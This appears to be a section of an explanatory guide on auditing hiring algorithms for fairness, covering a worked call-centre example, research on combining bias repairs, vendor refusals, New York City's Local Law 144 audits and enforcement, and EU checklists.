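Dividing the totals by the scores' standard deviation of about 0.485 gives 0.15 and 0.40. Nearly all the increase comes from customer-related words. The firm pays people to transcribe 200 of the applicants' recordings and finds that the software missed 5% of group A's words and 14% of group B's. Applicants say about 20 customer-related words each, so the software misses 1.0 per applicant in group A and 2.8 in group B. The 1.8-word difference is 0.3 standard deviations, which accounts for the whole increase on that predictor.

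So the fault is in a predictor, and question 3 should have revealed it. The firm had done that check properly, but on recordings made in an office. Applicants record at home, where background noise was more common for group B.

If the human transcripts had shown the same gap of 0.40, the software would not have been the cause. The likely cause would have been past recruiters, who may have hired from group B only people who talked about customers as much as group A did. The firm would have had to go back to question 4 and ask whether the word count matters enough to the job to justify the gap.

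To repair the model, the firm gets software that handles noise, asks its incumbents to record again at home, and retrains. Suppose the weights hardly change and the gap in customer-related words returns to 0.10. Among the same applicants, d falls to 0.18 and the impact ratio rises to 0.80. The firm used those applicants to find the fault, so it needs new ones for an independent test. It could have reached a similar d by penalising the gap in training, but that would have lowered the weight on a useful predictor for everyone and left the errors in the transcripts.

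Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, recommend listing the choices that could have caused a gap, changing the most likely one and testing again. They also found that this is hard. They gave 37 graduate students with some training in machine learning a lecture on how each stage can cause harm. The students then chose an application and tried to explain a harm and suggest a remedy. Many blamed "biased data" in general or proposed remedies that did not match the cause. One group said a child-welfare model harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, but nobody could explain how that would produce the disparity. The exercise lasted 30 minutes and the students had no data to examine, so it probably understates what a professional team could do.

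Searching for the cause of a disparity can take so long that the model changes before the search ends. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to an outside investigation of racial disparities in its lending model. The investigators found a gap between Black and White applicants, then tried many subsets of the predictors in search of a less discriminatory model. They found one that performed somewhat worse, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished. Black et al. think a search that considered every stage might have been faster. An auditor should at least agree with the vendor on which version to audit and what happens if it changes.

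### Repairs that interfere with each other

A repair can undo something that an earlier check established. Closing the gap in an unbiased model's scores, for instance, usually creates predictive bias.

The order of repairs matters too. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) applied a fairness correction and two kinds of data cleaning in different orders. On one dataset, correcting before cleaning gave a less fair result than cleaning first. Something similar could happen at a call centre with 900 agents from group A and 100 from group B. The firm gives each agent from group B a weight of nine, so that the groups count equally. It then deletes poor recordings, which make up 2% of group A's and 20% of group B's. Group B's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 45%. The firm should have cleaned the data before calculating the weights. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues,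 in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, investigated whether common error-detection methods flag some groups' records more than others'.

Improving one stage of a selection system can make a later stage less accurate. Suppose new speech software cuts the share of missed words from 19% to 3% in group A and from 35% to 9% in group B. The transcripts are better and the gap between groups narrows. But the scoring model was trained on the old word counts, so scores rise by about 0.19 points in group A and 0.30 in group B although nobody performs any better, and far more applicants pass the old cut-off. Retraining the scoring model would fix this example, but retraining is not always enough. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used a system for detecting cars and pedestrians to show that improving one model can make the models that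 depend on it worse, even after developers retrain them.

### Combining repairs

Developers often combine repairs. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined 204 software projects that use fairness tools and found that most apply them at several stages. Hickman and colleagues cite Feldman and Peake's *End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021) as evidence that a sequence of methods can beat a single one. Feldman and Peake trained a neural network on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and averaged the results over 100 runs. A minus sign in the table means that the model favours men.

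| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| Transform the predictors | 83.1% | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Change the training | 81.2% | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adjust the predictions | 77.8% | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Change the training and adjust the predictions | 81.1% | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| All three | 81.1% | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The full sequence did best on two of the study's three fairness measures, but by very little. Most of the improvement came from changing the training so that the network is trained against a second one, which predicts each person's sex from the first network's predictions. Transforming the predictors slightly worsened fairness by itself and added almost nothing to the combination. The gap in true positive rates also changed sign, so the corrected models favoured women.

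The result is even weaker for an American employer, because Hickman and colleagues consider two of the three methods illegal in hiring, which leaves only the change in training. The study therefore does not show that a legal sequence, such as oversampling followed by a penalty, works better than one legal method.

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) made a much larger comparison, testing nine methods and 50 combinations of them on four datasets. Two methods were usually fairer than one, but three were no more likely to be fairer than two, and they did worse than two on accuracy measures 75% of the time. The combination that appeared most often among the ten best used three methods, and replacing the last of them produced the combination that appeared most often among the ten worst.

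Ghai and colleagues also found that, on the census data, 13 methods or combinations reduced the gap between groups in how often the model missed high earners. With 10 of the 13, the model missed more high earners in at least one group than the uncorrected model did. An auditor who hears that a gap has closed should therefore ask for each group's error rate before and after the correction.

These studies split their data at random. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) used a harder test, training models to predict strokes on 8,777 patients from six American states, then testing them on 2,383 patients from five other states about two years later. Only 22.3% of single methods and 26.2% of combinations reduced the gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex. On average, the gap grew by 0.07 with one method and by 0.16 with a combination. On artificial data,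 where the researchers had built in the faults the methods were meant to correct, combinations had reduced the gap about twice as much as single methods.

The change of place and time is one plausible reason for the poor results. The stroke rate was 14.8% in the test sample, compared with 7.1% in the training sample. Some combinations still did well, including one that reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no loss of accuracy. But with so many combinations, a few would look good by chance. A firm that wants to combine repairs should add them one at a time, keep only those that help, and confirm the result on new applicants.

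A firm also can't safely leave the whole job to AI agents. The exploratory study *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) found that agents built models that were less accurate and less fair than those experts had designed, and that asking the agents for fairer models did not reliably help.

### When the vendor will not answer

If the firm buys its model, the vendor holds most of the evidence on questions 1, 3 and 5 to 10. The firm holds the evidence on questions 13 and 15, because only it knows whom its recruiters chose. The remaining questions require evidence from both. For example, the vendor knows how its scores differ between groups, but the firm sets the cut-off and has the later ratings. This division also limits who can fix problems. Defrance and colleagues note that an outsider cannot correct training data that the vendor keeps private.

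Vendors often refuse to answer, as in Barcelona. Hickman and colleagues call it a "major red flag" when a vendor won't share its records of how it built a model, since the employer will probably be liable for any discrimination. A refusal doesn't prove a fault, though, and how much an auditor can infer from it depends on how often vendors with sound models also refuse. Suppose 30% of vendors have a particular fault, and 60% of those refuse to answer a question about it. If 40% of vendors without the fault refuse too, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a fault only from 30% to 39%. If just 10% of them refuse, it rises to 72%. Refusing to reveal the exact weights is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but refusing to say when the test took place is much stronger evidence, because the answer is two dates and reveals no trade secrets.

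The deployer can run some tests of its own:

| What the vendor withholds | What the deployer can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the training sample | Compare accuracy between groups among its own hires | Accuracy for groups it rarely hires |
| The outcome used in training | Compare scores with several outcomes of its own | Whether the original ratings were biased |
| Predictors and weights | Change one thing in a recording, such as background noise, and score it again | The effect of anything it did not change |
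| Test results | Run a silent trial | How the model performs for other employers |

An auditor should report any unanswered question as unanswered and draw only the conclusions that the available evidence supports. Without the vendor's help, an auditor can soundly report that "the gap among 1,000 applicants at this firm was d = 0.18", but not that "the model is unbiased". If the missing answer concerns the outcome or the test sample and the firm cannot supply the answer itself, the auditor has no basis for saying that the scores are equally accurate across groups, and the firm has a good reason to buy from another vendor.

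### The order of the checks

The checklist follows the order in which developers build a model. For an audit it makes more sense to begin with answers that are cheap to get and could invalidate the rest:

1. Find out who was in the training and test samples, when they were recorded, and whether the model uses a protected characteristic (1, 6, 9, 10).
2. Check the outcome, because every measure of accuracy depends on it (2).
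3. Check the predictors, using recordings like those that applicants will make (3, 4, 7).
4. Examine the training objective and the weights (5, 8).
5. Measure the gap and the accuracy for each group (11, 12).
6. Check how people use the scores, then monitor them (13, 14, 15).

If the firm in the example had followed this order, it would have learned at the first step that its test included no applicants, before it spent money comparing transcripts of office recordings.

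The order of the checks shows which answers a change makes out of date, but it shouldn't be treated as a timetable. Hickman and colleagues say that developers often go back and forth between stages, for example collecting more data after a poor test result. By the time an auditor reaches the last step, the developers may have changed something at the third. If they switch to new speech software, for example, the check on the ratings is still valid, but the firm has to repeat most of the checks from the third step onwards. The firm should therefore record each answer with its date and the version of the model. Hickman and colleagues suggest using model cards for this, which are short standard summaries of how developers built a model, how it performed and what it is for.

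Going back also uses up test data. A firm with a lagged sample of 1,000 applicants could use 500 to look for faults and keep the other 500 to test the final version. The margin of error on its final estimate of d would then be about 0.18, instead of 0.13 with all 1,000.

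## What audits and checklists have achieved in practice

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the models built by firms that were given a fairness checklist with those built by firms that were not. The evidence on whether audits and checklists lead to fairer selection consists mostly of interviews with engineers, small experiments on what engineers notice, and several studies of one New York City law.

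### What engineers want from a checklist

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist designed with 48 people who worked on AI systems at 12 technology companies. The researchers began with 14 interviews, then discussed drafts with 38 people in workshops. The first draft covered six stages, from the initial idea for a system to changes after launch, with six to fourteen items for each.

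Many participants said that their companies dealt with fairness haphazardly. An engineer might spot a problem and mention it to a colleague, but no step in the process required anyone to look for problems. Raising a problem could also delay a product, and some people feared that doing so would hurt their careers. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Participants hoped that a formal checklist would let anyone raise a concern without being labelled a troublemaker. One had seen this happen with checks on whether disabled people could use a product. Teams at first released products that failed those checks, but later held them back.

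Participants expected it to be especially hard to ask the people affected for their views and to monitor fairness after launch. Teams typically tracked speed, revenue and the number of users after launch, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. Some also did not know how to monitor a system once they had handed it to a customer. Questions 13 and 14 may therefore go unanswered even at a vendor that tests its models carefully.

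The study by Madaio and colleagues is good evidence of why fairness work gets neglected, but weak evidence that a checklist would help, because it recorded what people expected a checklist to do, not its actual effects. Madaio and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the participants probably cared more about fairness than most engineers.

### Box-ticking

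Several participants feared that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. They compared it with security checklists, which people had completed before wrongly assuming that their software was safe. One pointed out that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game.

This has precedents in aviation. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots skipped or combined checklist items that they thought other checks made redundant, and sometimes missed critical actions as a result. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

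Madaio and colleagues reply that a checklist can start a discussion instead of ending one. Their model is structural engineering, where engineers use checklists to confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks. Their own checklist includes instructions to "define fairness criteria" but sets no thresholds. They also cite research on surgery, which found that after hospitals introduced checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen.

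This reply is convincing for questions that require judgement, such as whether a predictor is relevant to the job. For the rest, requiring evidence with each answer would help more. A vendor can easily say yes to "Do you monitor for bias?" but would find it harder to answer "What was d last quarter, and how many applicants did you have from each group?" Somebody still has to check the evidence, since a vendor can also produce meaningless numbers.

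Some experimental evidence suggests that documentation helps engineers notice ethical problems in data. In a small study published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven also received a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's origins and collection methods. They mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

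In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, however, reminding engineers that algorithms can be biased had little effect on the bias of their finished models. The reminder may have helped less than a datasheet because a datasheet contains facts about the data at hand, while a general reminder leaves engineers to find the problem themselves. If so, a checklist should work better when the answers contain specific facts, such as who was in the training sample.

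### What New York City's audit law covers

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires yearly independent audits of automated tools that employers use to choose among candidates for jobs in the city. If a tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If it only scores them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median, and calculates impact ratios from those shares.

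The audit required by law covers half of question 11 of the fifteen, since it must report selection rates but not differences in average scores. It also covers part of question 13, because most audits use data from live use and employers have to repeat them. The required statistics do not measure the accuracy of the scores, so a model that gave everyone a random score would do very well. They also do not cover the outcome variable, the predictors, the training or what recruiters do with the scores.

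The law also leaves out age and disability. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this.

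Using the median as the cut-off is a particular weakness, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by d = 0.25:

| Share of all applicants who pass | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 34% | 26% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.82 even if it interviewed only the top tenth, where the ratio is 0.64.

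Some firms that sell these audits also see problems with them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the required tests as a minimum and list difficulties with the data requirements, the groups covered, the impact ratios and the reliability of the data. Their firm sells a broader kind of audit, so it would benefit if the law required more, but others have found much the same problems.

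### Why so few employers published audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

Employers have a great deal of freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated tool under the law, and if they decide that it doesn't, they have no duty to publish anything. An employer without an audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because the absence of an audit does not prove a violation.

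The compliance rate therefore can't be determined from the number of audits alone. If 40% of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that about 12% of those employers complied. If only 5% used one, the rate would be about 90%. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth, since automated hiring software is common among large employers.

Publishing audits has not helped applicants much either. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

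### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of work, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick works for the ACLU, which has its own complaint against a hiring vendor, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

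At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with an earlier result from Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about half of audits with 18 ratios will have at least one that low. Some of these low ratios will mean little because they come from small groups, but others may be serious.

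The ratios are often unreliable. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. Some of those auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 whatever tool the employer uses. Another audit's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

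Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but these data could come from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Some audits on different employers' websites had many identical figures, which suggests that the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 separate analyses.

Missing data are an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

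s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

When some applicants' group is unknown, a group's selection rate is lowest if all of them belong to it and were rejected, and highest if all of them belong to it and were selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, an impact ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20.

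On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead divided the applicants with no recorded group among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it still counts ratios that could be below 0.8, whether or not they are. An auditor could narrow the range considerably by reporting how many of the applicants with no recorded group were selected, which the law does not require.

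Despite this, people made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools when most of the applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This may partly reflect which audits get published, since the law gives an employer with a bad result a reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

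The audits also cannot show whether hiring became fairer after the law took effect. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports reused data from the same period as the 2023 ones, and many did not indicate whether the tool had changed.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The comptroller called the department's enforcement ineffective.

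This was partly because the department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. These are the employers that an enforcement agency most needs to find. Publishing a poor result also gave rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and employers that published nothing had little reason to expect a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day.

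The city has promised improvements, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) presents the review as a warning to companies. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). Better enforcement would probably lead to more audits, but each would still cover less than one question on the checklist unless the required contents also changed.

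Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. This would solve part of the problem, because the agency could compare the register with vendors' lists of customers. The register would also preserve old audits. But if employers still decided for themselves whether the law covered their tools, some would not register.

### A vendor that volunteered

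The best-known voluntary audit in hiring examined pymetrics, the vendor whose applicants Bommasani and colleagues later studied. A team from Northeastern University published the audit in 2021. Pymetrics paid for it and gave the team its source code and data, and some pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper.

The auditors mainly checked whether the software did what the company said, such as whether it tested each model for adverse impact before release and whether someone could get around the test. They examined seven models and found that the safeguards worked as described, a useful finding that outsiders could not have established without the code. But the audit did not test whether the scores predicted job performance, or whether live selection rates stayed as equal as they had been before release. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in some positions, so an employer would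 have been wrong to treat the audit as proof of fair selection.

The payment and shared authorship are reasons for caution, though there is no sign they changed the findings. The limited scope seems more important. The auditors had unusually good access to the software but did not follow the applicants, the reverse of the Barcelona audit.

### Guiding questions for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires much more than the New York law. Providers of recruitment software will have to manage risks, govern their data, keep documentation and logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and security. These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of their effects.

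*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the duties into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, developed with help from a bank's software and compliance teams. It covers a company that builds a recruitment system around someone else's language model and does no training of its own. The table pairs paraphrases of some of the paper's questions with questions from the stage-by-stage checklist.

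| Checklist question | Related guiding question | What the guiding questions add |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (2) | How did you choose the target labels for testing? | Who labelled the data, and whether they had varied perspectives |
| Predictors (3, 4) | Which features do you assume predict job performance? | Which languages the system supports, and how you checked any translation |
| Test sample (9) | Do the test data represent the real context of use? | Where the data came from, and whether you may use them |
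| Monitoring (13, 14) | Which outputs would you treat as signs of a risk? | What could go wrong if the language model changes or fails |
| Use of scores (15) | What helps recruiters interpret a score? | Whether the instructions explain the limits of the test data |

The guiding questions are better suited to proving that a company has done its legal duty, and each refers to the article of the Act behind it. The checklist's fifteen questions are more specific about statistics and name the group difference and equal accuracy. One guiding question is how developers chose their evaluation metrics, which a company could answer with good documentation without ever calculating d.

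Length is a drawback. At ten minutes each, the 488 questions would take about 81 hours, or two working weeks, and many answers would need evidence from several people. A tired compliance team will be tempted to reuse old answers. Punzi and colleagues leave testing the questions with users to future work.

They also show that some questions may be impossible to answer. The Act requires the developer of a language model to give companies that build on it only general information about the model and its training data, while more detailed documentation goes to the authorities. Yet the company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for showing that the system complies. If the model is closed, the company can test it only from outside. The Act encourages the EU's AI Office to draft voluntary contract terms on sharing such information, but Punzi and colleagues report that none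 have appeared.

### The European Data Protection Board's checklist

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a checklist for AI audits in 2024. Galdón-Clavell, who led the Barcelona audit, wrote it as an outside expert, and it is not the Board's official position. Like the fifteen questions, it covers sources of bias from data preparation to the use of the results.

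The checklist adds questions about privacy law, such as whether the company has a legal basis for using people's data and needs all the data it collects. Auditors also map the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model. The checklist ends with a public report, as in New York.

Its most useful addition for a deployer may be an optional adversarial audit, in which testers examine a working system from outside without relying on the company's account of it. They might submit applications from invented people who differ in one respect, or collect results from real users. The call-centre firm could run such an audit if its vendor refused to share test results.
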